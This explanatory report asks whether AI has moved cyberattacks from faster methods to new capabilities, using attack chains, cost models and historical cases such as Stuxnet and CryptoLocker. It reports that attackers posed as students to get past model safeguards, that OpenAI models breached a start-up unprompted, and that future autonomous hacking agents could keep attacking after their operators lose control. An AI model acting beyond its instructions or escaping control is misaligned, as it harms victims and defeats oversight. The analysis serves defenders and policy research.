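# Warning signs that AI misuse has moved from faster attacks to new capabilities

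## Background: how attacks work and who sees AI being misused

AI misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. An AI system that causes harm without anyone telling it to is a separate problem. The best-documented kind of misuse is hacking. Criminal gangs and state hacking units, which security analysts call threat actors, use AI models to write malicious programs, look for weak points in software and sort through stolen files. AI companies and security firms describe what they observe in threat-intelligence reports. For years, they said in most of these reports that AI made attackers more productive without giving them new capabilities.

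OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) found in October 2025 that attackers were still using AI to speed up existing methods. But in November 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers' use of AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold". Does AI still only speed up familiar attacks, or has it begun to make new ones possible?

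An efficiency gain lets attackers carry out a familiar attack on the same kinds of target faster, more cheaply or more often. A new capability lets them achieve something that was out of practical reach before, either for one actor or for the whole world. Defenders have to respond to the two differently. If a company takes a month to install security fixes and attackers learn to strike within a week of a fix coming out, the company has to install fixes faster. But if gangs that could only attack flaws with a published fix start finding flaws that nobody else knows about, installing fixes promptly is no longer enough to keep them out.

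### One intrusion, stage by stage

Hackers usually need several steps to get what they want. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe these steps as an attack chain, which runs from choosing a target to theft or damage. In an invented example, a gang plans to copy the files of a furniture maker with 300 employees, lock its computers and demand a ransom.

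The gang starts with reconnaissance, or finding out what there is to attack. The company's job advertisements mention the software it uses. A scan of its internet addresses finds a server that employees use to log in from home, which is running outdated software. An AI model can do most of this tedious work. It can read thousands of company websites, interpret the scans and rank possible victims by how much they could pay.

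Next the gang prepares code to get into the server and malware (malicious software) to use once inside. Attackers ask AI for help with this step more than any other. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Anthropic's Claude models to develop attack tools, mostly malware, and nearly 65% had used the models to disguise files or code from security software.

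On a Friday night the gang runs its code against the old server and takes control of it. If the first attempt fails, a model can read the error message and correct the code. The gang could instead have sent an employee a convincing email, written by a model, with a link to a fake login page. Once inside, the gang installs a small program that lets it back in if someone restarts the machine.

The server itself holds nothing worth stealing, so the gang has to spread. It finds an administrator's password stored there, logs in to a second machine with it, and carries on until it reaches the company's files. This is lateral movement. It is hard to script in advance, because every network is different and the intruder has to decide what to try next before somebody notices. A model can explain an unfamiliar system or suggest the next machine to try, but only 54 of the 832 accounts, or 6.5%, used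 Claude for lateral movement. (Anthropic picked accounts whose activity it knew in detail, so the share among attackers in general may be different.)

Finally, the gang copies the payroll and the unreleased designs, encrypts the company's disks and leaves a ransom note. At this stage, a model can pick the most damaging documents out of a million files and write the note in the victim's language.

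The gang fails if the company stops it at any stage, so AI help with a single stage may change very little. If AI cuts the preparation from two weeks to a day, but nobody in the gang can navigate an unfamiliar network, the gang still can't steal the designs. AI help matters most at the stage that used to stop that particular gang.

### Flaws, exploits and fixes

The gang got in through a flaw, which is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its maker never intended. An exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. An exploit's value to an attacker depends largely on who else knows about the flaw.

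A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's vendor knows of it or has a fix, so the vendor has had zero days to respond. An n-day is a flaw that has been public for some number of days, *n*, and usually has a fix that many users have not yet installed. The furniture maker's server had an n-day, since a newer version of the software was available and nobody had installed it. If the flaw had been a zero-day, the company could not have removed it and could only have limited the damage, for instance by keeping the login server well separated from its files.

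Fixes also help attackers. Anyone who compares a program before and after an update can see which parts changed, and so roughly where the flaw was. A skilled person can then write an exploit and use it on any machine that has not been updated. AI can now do this work too. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) describes a system named exploit_agent that examined developers' updates, identified the weaknesses they repaired and built attacks on computers still running the old version.

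Finding a zero-day is usually harder, because no update shows where the flaw is, but the models have become good at this too. Guru and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws at close to the level of the most skilled human researchers. A month earlier, in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google announced that it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit it believed AI had helped to develop, the first such case it had reported. Most intrusions still don't need a zero-day. Matthews quoted John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, as saying in November that attackers for the most part "are still going after known, unfixed issues".

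### What ATT&CK records

Analysts who compare intrusions need common names for what intruders do. Most take them from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue. The American non-profit MITRE started it in 2013 to document attacks on Windows networks and has since extended it to cloud services, phones and industrial equipment.

MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the reason for an action, a technique as the way to achieve that aim, and a procedure as the exact form the technique took in a real case. When the gang took the administrator's password, its tactic was "credential access", its technique was copying stored passwords out of the system, and its procedure was the specific program it ran on that server. Some techniques have sub-techniques, which describe the method more narrowly. Unlike the stages of an attack chain, the tactics have no fixed order, because intruders change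 their aims and often return to an earlier step. The current version, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to 13 October, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks.

A new capability may not appear promptly, or at all, as a new entry in ATT&CK. MITRE compiles the catalogue mainly from published threat intelligence and incident reports and updates it twice a year, so an entry normally appears well after the first attack of its kind. ATT&CK also names single actions, whereas AI may change how an attacker combines them. Guru and colleagues matched all 13,873 actions in their data to entries in the version then current. But that version had no entry for an AI system that runs a whole chain of stages by itself or decides mid-attack where to go next, which they considered the most dangerous behaviour they had seen. The October version adds an AI-assisted breach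 of Mexican government systems and some techniques that involve AI.

### From chatbot to agent

A hacker who uses a chatbot has to describe the situation, copy and run the command it suggests, paste the result back and ask again. The hacker is still the slowest part of the process and has to know enough to describe the situation properly.

An agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools over many steps. The model itself only produces text, so it relies on scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and memory and links its steps together. The scaffolding passes the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a network scanner. The model replies with a command, the scaffolding runs it and returns the output, and the model chooses the next command. Notes saved along the way stop the model from losing track. In the furniture maker's case, an agent could have scanned the server, tried an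 exploit, read the error, tried another exploit and begun searching for passwords while the gang was asleep.

In 2025, Anthropic caught an espionage campaign whose operators had connected ordinary open-source hacking tools to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Guru and colleagues, the model scanned networks, exploited a flaw in a web server, collected keys and used them to move through a victim's cloud systems, while people set the overall direction and ordered the final download. The campaign involved 30 ATT&CK techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts in the same study had used, so a count of techniques would not have singled it out.

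In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described agents that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors without a person's help. Attackers have since found ways to make agents complete long tasks. In September, ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* covered a case from earlier in the year in which agents broke into a cloud system, then planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours. Attackers also do not have to write their own scaffolding. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warns of "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers who use ready-made frameworks for penetration testing, which means breaking into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses.

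### Who sees what

Four groups observe AI misuse, and each of them sees a different piece of an attack.

AI companies see what people type into their services and how the models reply. This is the only direct evidence of what an attacker wanted from AI and how much the model helped. OpenAI reported and shut down more than 40 networks of abusive accounts between February 2024 and October 2025. But a company often cannot tell whether the code its model wrote worked on a victim, and it cannot always tell who is asking. Google has described attackers who posed as students or researchers to get past a model's safeguards, and Matthews mentions criminals who steal access to paid AI services and resell it, so that the account belongs to an innocent customer. Each company also sees only its own service. Egan and Nie (2026), in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They’re Happening*, point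 out that Anthropic caught the espionage campaign only because the attackers happened to use Claude.

Victims call in security firms after a break-in, and the firms examine logs, leftover malware and the order in which the intruder moved. They know what the attack achieved, but they seldom have the prompts, and a script written by a model can look just like one written by a person. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) reports that attackers who use these agent frameworks give up stealth for speed, so their activity is easier to notice while it lasts. The firms see only attacks on their own clients, and they are busy. Researchers at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, cited in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026), warn that security teams will have to reorganise to handle the workload.

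Governments receive incident reports from many victims, so they could in principle spot a pattern that no single firm would. A 2022 US law sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents in critical infrastructure such as power and water. These reports are meant to get help to victims quickly, and Egan and Nie found that the US government had no systematic way to tell whether an attack had relied on new AI capabilities or on conventional methods. A federal board that investigated major incidents in depth might have filled this gap, but the Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025.

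Independent researchers sometimes find servers that hackers forgot to secure, which may hold the attack software, its instructions and the stolen data together. Google's researchers found exploit_agent this way. Finding such a server takes luck, and the evidence comes mostly from careless attackers. Criminal forums show what sellers advertise and what buyers ask for, though an advertisement is weak evidence that a product works.

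Some organisations combine several of these positions. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on break-ins investigated by its security firm Mandiant, on the use of its Gemini models and on its own research, so Google may be able to connect a prompt with a victim. Even then, nobody can count the intrusions that no victim has noticed, and detection is slow. Egan and Nie cite an average of eight months for an organisation to identify and contain a breach. The cause of a trend is also hard to establish. Bengio and colleagues note that a rise in recorded attacks could come from AI assistance or from better detection.

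The largest blind spot is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. No company holds the prompts or has an account to ban, and a skilled user can remove the safeguards. These models are only months behind the best commercial ones. An attack that uses one can still leave traces on the victim's network, but an investigator who finds them may be unable to tell that AI was involved. Attackers banned by Anthropic or OpenAI can also carry on with a downloaded model, so a fall in the misuse these companies report could mean that there are fewer attackers or only that they have switched models.

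## Deciding what counts as a new capability

In November 2026 Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Commenting on the same attacks, Hultquist, its chief threat analyst, said the attackers relied on no "groundbreaking methods" but worked "with much greater speed and scale". Mancini quotes both statements in *Google* (2026). Both can be true, because an attack can run without human direction and still use only old methods. Deciding whether attackers have a new capability therefore means distinguishing autonomy from novelty, and both from speed, scale and skill.

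### Five changes that reports run together

The table applies each change to the gang that attacked the furniture maker.

| Change | Example | Is it a new capability? |
|---|---|---|
| The same attack, faster | The gang prepares in a day instead of two weeks | Usually an efficiency gain |
| The same attack, on more targets | The gang attacks 50 furniture makers a month instead of two | An efficiency gain, if the victims are of the same kind |
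| The same attack, by less skilled people | Someone who has never broken into a network does what the gang did, with a model's help | New to that person, old to the world |
| The same attack, without human direction | An agent carries out the intrusion while the gang sleeps | Not by itself; it depends on what the agent achieves |
| An attack nobody could do before | An attacker gets past a defence that had stopped everyone | New to the world |

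Researchers have grouped these changes in different ways. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the expansion of existing threats, through more attackers, more frequent attacks and more targets, from the introduction of new ones. New threats are attacks that require something impractical for humans, such as choosing the flight path of every drone in a swarm. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses three groups: "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks; "throughput uplift", which adds speed and scale; and new risks from autonomous systems.

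If a novice breaks into a bank with a model's help, the case falls under existing threats in the 2018 scheme but under gains in capability in the 2025 scheme. Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the attack was new. They would stop disagreeing if each said to whom it was new.

Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, uses the broad term "attack compression" for any reduction in the time, skill, cost or coordination an attacker needs. The term is useful for estimating total risk, since attacks can do much more damage without belonging to a new class. It is less useful for spotting a new capability, because it covers both a gang that saves a week and a novice who breaks into a network for the first time.

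### New to the actor or new to the world

A capability that is new only to one kind of actor can matter more than one that is new to the world. Suppose a hospital's defences would stop anyone except a few state hacking units, which have no interest in attacking it. If a thousand criminal gangs learn to do what those units do, the hospital is in serious danger for the first time, even though nobody has invented a new method of attack.

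*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), suggests that attackers with mid-level resources are gaining the most from AI. It draws on a judgement by the security firm CrowdStrike that moderately resourced groups, such as the ransomware gang Akira and North Korea's hackers, are "highly likely to benefit the most". These groups know enough to check and repair a model's output, but used to lack the people to work quickly and on a large scale. Russian and Chinese state hackers have mostly refined things they could already do, and beginners often can't recognise the mistakes in a model's code.

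CSIS describes the overall change as "in timelines, not in type". But it also finds that AI is narrowing the gap between mid-tier and elite attackers and may "expand who is able to execute these attacks". The ability to execute them is a new capability for the groups that close the gap.

Other evidence on who gains is less clear. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used estimates from human experts and from language models that simulated experts. It estimated that the AI systems of the time raised the risk in nearly all of its attack scenarios, but found no clear link between the size of the increase and the attacker's capability. The scenarios also differed in their targets and methods, which could have hidden a link. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which Koch cites, expects that in the near term only highly capable actors will use the full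 potential of frontier AI in advanced operations.

These findings may not conflict. A state unit could get more out of a model than anyone else but still attack only victims it could have reached before. A mid-tier gang could use the same model less effectively and still succeed at attacks it used to fail at. Analysts looking for capabilities that are new to an actor therefore have good reason to start with mid-tier groups, but CrowdStrike's judgement is weak grounds for ignoring the others.

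### The counterfactual test

An outcome reached with AI shows a capability that is new to an actor if the actor could not have reached it with the staff, money, time and non-AI tools it had. Otherwise, AI gave the actor an efficiency gain, however impressive.

Suppose a gang has five members, $50,000 and three months, and wants to break into a server with a known flaw for which nobody has published an exploit. If one member could write the exploit in six weeks, a model that writes it overnight saves the gang six weeks. If no member could write it but a seller offers one for $10,000, the model saves the gang $10,000. But if the only person who could write it is a freelancer who charges $200,000, the model lets the gang break into a server it otherwise couldn't. That capability is new to the gang, even though the freelancer already had it.

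"Outcome" here means what happens to the victim. A gang that uses an AI agent to steal files it could have stolen by hand has gained a new method but not a new capability.

Analysts have to estimate what an attacker would have done without AI, because nobody can observe it. Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring how long a model takes compared with people or non-AI tools, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs and how easily it repeats the task on other targets. They focus on bottlenecks, the stages where attackers need the most time, money or skill. When they tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in early 2025, it solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges and only one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI mainly added speed and scale.

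*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes exploits that the model wrote in hours and that expert penetration testers said would have taken them weeks. The model saves those experts time. It also gave a new capability to Anthropic engineers with no formal security training, who asked it to find, overnight, a flaw that would let an outsider run code on someone else's machine and woke up to a complete, working exploit. Because the same model can speed up one user's work and give another user a new capability, a test of the model alone cannot show which a given attacker will get.

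### How lower costs create new victims

A fall in the cost of an attack can produce a new kind of harm even when the technique stays the same. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of yielding $2,000, making it worth $100 on average. If it takes $400 of labour per target, nobody attempts it. If a model cuts the cost to $20, each attempt earns $80 on average. Attackers can now profit from victims worth between $20 and $400 on average, which at a 5% success rate means people and firms that would pay between $400 and $8,000.

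The gang could always have attacked one of these victims at a loss, but it could not have kept attacking them by the thousand. At the old price, 10,000 attacks would have cost $4 million and brought in about $1 million. At the new price, they cost $200,000 and leave a profit of about $800,000. Mass extortion of small victims is therefore a new capability for the gang. If every other gang faced the same labour costs, it is also new to the world, even though an investigator looking at any single attack would find nothing unusual.

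The change can also be sudden when the cost of an attack falls gradually. If each victim is worth $100 to an attacker, a drop in cost from $400 to $150 per victim still leaves the attacks unprofitable, but a further drop to $90 makes all of these victims worth attacking.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, write the attacker's sum like this:

value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

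Because attacks used to be expensive to develop, attackers had to choose between putting a great deal of work into one rich target, such as a bank, and using one generic attack on millions of people. They also left unpopular software alone. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. A model that studies each victim cheaply lets an attacker tailor attacks to many victims at once.

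To test this, the researchers ran language models over half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A conventional scanner found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its hits were correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. The scanner cost $1.50, while the cheapest models cost $60 to $100. But a model also found, with no human help, that an executive was having an affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Previously, someone would have had to read the emails to discover that, and no criminal would pay a person to read every victim's emails.

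Some attacks have become much cheaper. In *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), a language model composes and directs a ransomware attack, and one complete run of the prototype used about $0.70 worth of GPT-5. If 5% of victims paid, a ransom of $14 would cover the cost of the model, though a real gang would have other costs, such as collecting and laundering the money. Koch expects the main new victims to include Germany's small and mid-sized firms, many of which have no round-the-clock security staff and used to be too small to justify a tailored attack.

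### Asking which defence fails

The line between speed and capability may seem arbitrary if a large enough drop in cost counts as a new capability. People could have carried out almost any of these attacks without AI if they had unlimited staff and time. The counterfactual test excludes unlimited staff, but analysts still have to decide what was practical. One might assume that the gang could have recruited ten more members, and another that it could have recruited none. Bold claims about AI don't settle the matter either. In a talk covered in Schneier on Security's *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* (2022), the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted "a difference in kind" and immediately called this "a bit of hyperbole".

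Analysts can draw the line between faster attacks and new capabilities by asking which defences stop working. A defence relies on some assumption about attackers, and that assumption can fail at a definite point even if attackers improve gradually. For example, a company that installs every fix within 30 days assumes that attackers need longer than that to turn a fix into an exploit. If attackers cut that time from 90 days to 40, the company is as safe as before, but if they cut it from 40 days to 10, they can get in before the fix is installed.

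Several such assumptions are now in doubt. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* names two: that defenders have time to install fixes after a flaw becomes known, and that keeping a flaw's details secret stops attackers from using it. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, add others that operators of power, water and other critical systems have relied on, including that networks stay separate and that decisions happen at human pace.

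In the Mythos Preview tests, Carlini and colleagues distinguished hard barriers from friction, meaning defences that make an attack tedious but not impossible. A model run at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly, so hard barriers should hold up better. The model found flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that an outsider could trigger over a network, but even after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine, in some cases by combining up to four flaws. One defence it got past was the random placement of the system's code in memory, which the researchers count as a hard barrier, so a hard barrier can still fail if the attacker finds a second flaw that leads around it.

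The mathematics of layered defence also supports a distinction between more attacks and better ones. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers an attacker who has to get past *n* defences, each of which fails with probability *p*. If attackers make *N* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, an attacker who makes five attempts has only a 0.1% chance of success. If attackers make a million attempts instead, 200,000 times as many, the defender can restore the same level of safety with 25 defences of the same quality, only two and a half times as many.

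Now suppose there are still only five attempts, but AI lets the attackers get past five of the ten defences every time. Their chance of success rises from 0.1% to 7%. To reach 7% while still facing all ten defences, they would need about 340 attempts. *Defense in Depth* (2019) describes the same contrast. Each further increase in the number of attackers requires fewer extra defences than the last, while each further increase in their strength requires more.

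The formula treats defences as independent, but an intruder with an administrator's password may get past several at once. Companies also have different defences, so attackers may have a new capability against one company and only greater speed against another. Still, asking which defence fails gives analysts something they can check instead of a dispute over wording. It also explains the cost example, because small victims had been defended by the fact that attacking them wasn't profitable.

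### Four hard cases

When AI lets a novice complete an expert's task, the capability is new to the novice, provided that they could not already have bought the result, but it is not new to the world. A novice who breaks into a network may still be unable to spread through it. CSIS mentions Xanthorox AI, a criminal service that sells malicious code and instructions for as little as $300. The output of such tools often contains serious errors, which an unskilled buyer may not notice. Organisations have been safe partly because few people knew how to attack them, and they would lose that protection if novices started completing whole attacks.

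**A group has more exploits than it could manage without AI.** In May 2026 Google reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and test exploits for them. Google said this produced an arsenal that would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance". That is a reason to look for a capability new to the group, but it doesn't establish one. The test is what the group can do to victims, and no one has yet shown that APT45 got into places it could not have entered before. Google also gave no estimate of how many people the work would otherwise have taken, and a state-backed group may be able to assign more people. Because the flaws were public, a company that installs fixes promptly still has its main defence. A company that relied on using obscure software, for which attackers seldom kept exploits ready, may have lost that protection.

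**An attack that succeeds only because it outruns the human response can be a new capability, even if every step is familiar.** Many organisations rely on their defences to slow an intruder down until staff notice. In Lohn's model, the chance of getting past *n* defences unnoticed is e^(−λτn), where λ is the rate at which defenders detect intruders and τ is the time an intruder needs for each defence. If there are ten defences, each takes an hour to beat, and defenders detect intruders at an average rate of one per hour, an intruder has about one chance in 22,000. If an agent beats each defence in six minutes and the defenders get no faster, its chance is 37%. Extra staff might not give a human gang the same advantage, because each step depends on the result of the one before. If no human team could have moved fast enough, the capability is new to the world.

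A fast attack does not prove that speed mattered. As Lohn points out, stolen files travel no faster than the network allows, phishing can't proceed until someone opens the email, and intruders often move slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alarms. Defenders can also slow an attack down by requiring human approval for risky actions or by locking accounts. To establish that speed mattered, an analyst has to show that the defenders would have stopped the same attack at human speed.

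**An AI agent breaks into a system unasked.** In July 2026, OpenAI models breached the technology start-up Hugging Face in what Mancini calls the first case of rogue OpenAI models "escaping human prompts". Nobody had deliberately used the models to cause harm, so counting the breach as misuse would exaggerate what attackers have learned to do. The breach is still evidence of what the models can do. A criminal with access to a similar model might be able to do the same on purpose, if the model's safeguards allow it.

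### Agents that could run whole campaigns

A system that combined full autonomy with a high level of skill would be more than a faster tool. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, call such a system a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA. Their *When AI Runs the Operations*, published in Just Security, defines HACCAs as systems that run cyber campaigns from start to finish on their own, at the level of the most sophisticated criminal groups and state hackers. At a minimum, a HACCA could do alone what now takes ten or more experienced hackers several months and around a million dollars. The researchers chose this level because it is where hacking moves from opportunistic attacks to sustained campaigns with strategic effects.

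The definition requires both autonomy and skill. A highly skilled system that needs a person to direct each stage is not a HACCA, and neither is an agent that runs a crude phishing campaign by itself. The AI used in the espionage campaign that Anthropic caught in 2025 came closer, carrying out 80 to 90% of the work, but people still set the direction. The researchers see the campaign as a state trying out some of a HACCA's components. They think HACCAs could be technically feasible before the end of the decade if current trends continue.

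Whether such a system provides a new capability depends on who uses it. A leading intelligence agency can already run campaigns of this quality, so it would at first gain mostly speed and volume. A mid-tier criminal group might gain network skills that only an elite unit of the US National Security Agency has today. Even leading states might gain a new capability, because they run short of skilled people. The researchers cite work by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who found that Russia's cyber operations became markedly cruder within weeks of its invasion of Ukraine, as it used up the technical resources it had prepared. A state with HACCAs could attack every bank or power company in a country at once without a drop in quality.

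HACCAs could also use tactics that are hard for people to carry out remotely. For example, a HACCA could leave a small model on a victim's machine to read the files and send back only the most valuable ones, which defenders who watch for large data transfers might not notice. If its operators lost control of it, a HACCA could also continue attacking as an independent threat actor, and its attacks from then on would no longer be misuse.

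## How earlier changes in attack capability first became visible

Nobody can yet study a completed change in AI misuse to see which signs came first. Older changes in hacking are easier to study because we know how they ended. This section asks four questions about five of them: what became possible, what people could have observed beforehand, how long recognition took, and which indicator would have revealed the change. Recognition means that people other than the attackers understood what had become possible, which can happen long after someone first finds the malware.

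### The Morris worm, 1988

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. On 2 November 1988 Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one on the internet that had a capability new to the world. The audit office of the US Congress called it the first program to spread over a network by itself to vulnerable computers (GAO, 1989). Earlier viruses had mostly travelled on floppy disks that people shared.

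The press reported that the worm had infected about 6,000 machines. GAO traced this number to an estimate that 10% of MIT's computers were infected, which somebody then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections and losses between $100,000 and $10 million. The bottom of that loss range must be too low, since two government laboratories alone estimated their losses at $172,500.

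The techniques and conditions behind the Morris worm all existed before its release. Researchers at Xerox had described harmless worms in 1982. In 1987 a Christmas greeting that mailed itself onwards reportedly reached computers in over 130 countries. Morris's father had co-written a 1984 paper on the security of Unix, the operating system the worm attacked, and the paper covered how often simple password guesses worked. The internet had grown from about 200 listed computers in 1982 to more than 60,000, and roughly three-quarters of them ran some version of Unix. Even so, *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reports that the scale of the break-ins surprised almost everyone.

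The worm started at about 5 p.m., and less than ten hours later, at 2:38 a.m., a researcher at Berkeley warned a mailing list that the network was under attack. The defenders were lucky that the worm kept reinfecting the same machines until they slowed down or crashed, which users noticed. Experts told GAO that a slightly better program could have gone undetected for weeks.

The number of connected machines that shared the same weakness would have been a useful indicator. It would have shown how far a worm could spread, though it would not have revealed that a student was writing one. The number was partly measurable, since one study had guessed up to 30% of passwords from little more than the account name.

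### Exploit toolkits, from 2003

In the early 2000s, a professional who wanted to use a published exploit often had to repair it first. HD Moore, a penetration tester, got tired of this and wrote Metasploit, a free program that holds tested exploits in a standard form. It gave less skilled people a capability that experts already had.

Moore released it in October 2003 with 11 exploits. Rapid7's *Metasploit Hits 1000 Exploits* (2012) records 177 in March 2007 and 1,000 in December 2012, by which time the project was adding about four a week. (Rapid7 is the security company that bought Metasploit in 2009.)

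Before Metasploit existed, *Tracking and Tracing Cyber Attacks* (2002) observed that attacks were becoming more sophisticated while the average attacker knew less, because experts wrote tools that novices could run with a click. The paper came from the CERT Coordination Center, an emergency team that the US government had set up after the Morris worm. The paper also described a cycle in which attacks on a flaw peak when easy tools become widespread, well after an expert discovers the flaw.

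Many experts dismissed Metasploit. Moore (2010) recalls in *Metasploit and Money* that they first told him it was a terrible idea or badly built, and then that it was a toy for "script kiddies", amateurs who run other people's code. They were judging the program's quality, but it mattered more how many people could now use an exploit.

Amateurs may not have been the first to benefit. *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks* (Ramirez-Silva and Dacier, 2007) examined four years of data from about 50 sets of decoy computers in 30 countries. Attacks that matched a new Metasploit exploit peaked the day after its release and mostly stopped within another day or two. The researchers had expected attacks to build up and fade slowly as word spread among amateurs, and concluded that organised groups were running each new exploit against the whole internet at once. This evidence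 is weaker than it looks because the numbers were small and the main analysis kept only attack patterns whose busiest day fell within five days of a release, which guaranteed some kind of peak.

Criminals built their own toolkits, which attacked the browsers of people who visited a booby-trapped website. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) dates these kits to at least 2006. By 2012 a criminal could rent the most popular one, Blackhole, for up to $500 a month, including updates. Blackhole was behind 29% of the 77,000 malicious web addresses in the study. Little in the kits was original. Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013) reports an analysis that traced all 18 exploits it examined from the top 20 kits to published research or earlier espionage attacks.

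*Shattered Windows* (Rich, 2013) credits Josh Corman with "HD Moore's Law", which holds that the power of casual attackers grows at the same rate as Metasploit. The term existed by 2011, eight years after Metasploit's first release and nine years after CERT's warning. The best early indicator was probably the price and effort of getting a working exploit. Analysts could judge both by examining the toolkits.

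### Stuxnet, found in 2010

In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, looked into computers in Iran that kept restarting and found a worm, later named Stuxnet. It did no damage on most machines, but at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, it changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. No earlier publicly known attack had used software to destroy industrial equipment.

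The security firm Symantec counted about 100,000 computers infected with the Stuxnet worm by late September 2010, about 60% of them in Iran. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Iran was enriching uranium in 4,920 centrifuges in May 2009 and in 3,772 the following January. The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank, estimated that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran's president admitted in November 2010 that software had caused problems in a limited number of them.

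Before Stuxnet, there had been public warnings that software could cause physical damage. In 2000 a disgruntled contractor in Australia took over a sewage system by radio and released about 800,000 litres of sewage. In 2007 engineers at a US government laboratory in Idaho wrecked a large diesel generator by sending it commands, and CNN broadcast the video. Some of the flaws Stuxnet exploited had also surfaced before. Symantec found that criminals had used one in 2008 and that a hacking magazine had described another in 2009, but Microsoft had fixed neither. The attackers' contribution was to combine all this with detailed knowledge of one plant.

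Analysts were slow to recognize what Stuxnet did. Symantec later discovered that somebody had uploaded an early version to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, where nobody understood what it was. Stuxnet was discovered in 2010, but analysts didn't work out that it was changing the speed of motors until November of that year, three years after the earliest known copy was uploaded.

Monitoring computer networks probably would not have caught Stuxnet early. The earliest public sign was nuclear inspectors' counts of Iran's centrifuges, but these were ambiguous because the centrifuges often broke anyway. To detect the attack early, somebody would have had to connect those counts with a strange file on a malware-scanning service.

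### Ransomware and cryptocurrency, from 2013

Attackers use ransomware to lock a victim's files and demand money for the key. According to *Cybersecurity* (2022), the first example was the AIDS Trojan of 1989. It arrived on floppy disks and told victims to mail $189 to a post office box in Panama. Its weaknesses as a business were that experts could undo the encryption and that money sent by post was slow to arrive and easy to trace.

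In 1996, two cryptographers, Adam Young and Moti Yung, showed how an attacker could encrypt a victim's files without leaving the unlocking key on the victim's machine. Collecting ransoms remained difficult for longer. Criminals tried prepaid cards and online payment services, but a card held only a few hundred dollars and the authorities could shut down a payment company. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, let victims send any sum abroad without a bank that could block or reverse the transfer.

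The ransomware CryptoLocker combined strong encryption with Bitcoin payments in September 2013. By April 2014 it had infected more than 234,000 computers, according to the US Justice Department, which also cited an estimate that victims paid over $27 million in the first two months. CryptoLocker also accepted prepaid cards, so cryptocurrency became essential only later, when gangs began demanding millions from companies. Extortion on that scale was new, even though it relied on existing techniques.

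One early sign was criminal spending on exploits. In January 2013, eight months before CryptoLocker appeared, Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013) reported that Blackhole's author was buying custom exploits for a more expensive kit, which appeared to be contributing to a wave of online extortion. Criminals don't usually pay for exclusive tools unless they expect to earn the money back.

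The US government issued a public alert about CryptoLocker within two months, but the size of the problem took years to become clear. American financial institutions reported about $1.2 billion in ransomware-related payments for 2021, almost three times the 2020 total, according to the Treasury's financial crimes unit. Much of the growth came from better organisation. *Ransomware and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes developers who rent out their programs, with technical support, for a share of the profits. Gangs also began to steal files before locking them and threaten to publish them, so even a victim with good backups had a reason to pay. One rental operation, LockBit, accounted for 44% of all ransomware incidents in 2022, according to *Ransomware 3.0*.

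Ransom income would have been the indicator to watch. Every Bitcoin payment appears in a public ledger, so anyone who knew a gang's addresses could add up what it earned.

### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017

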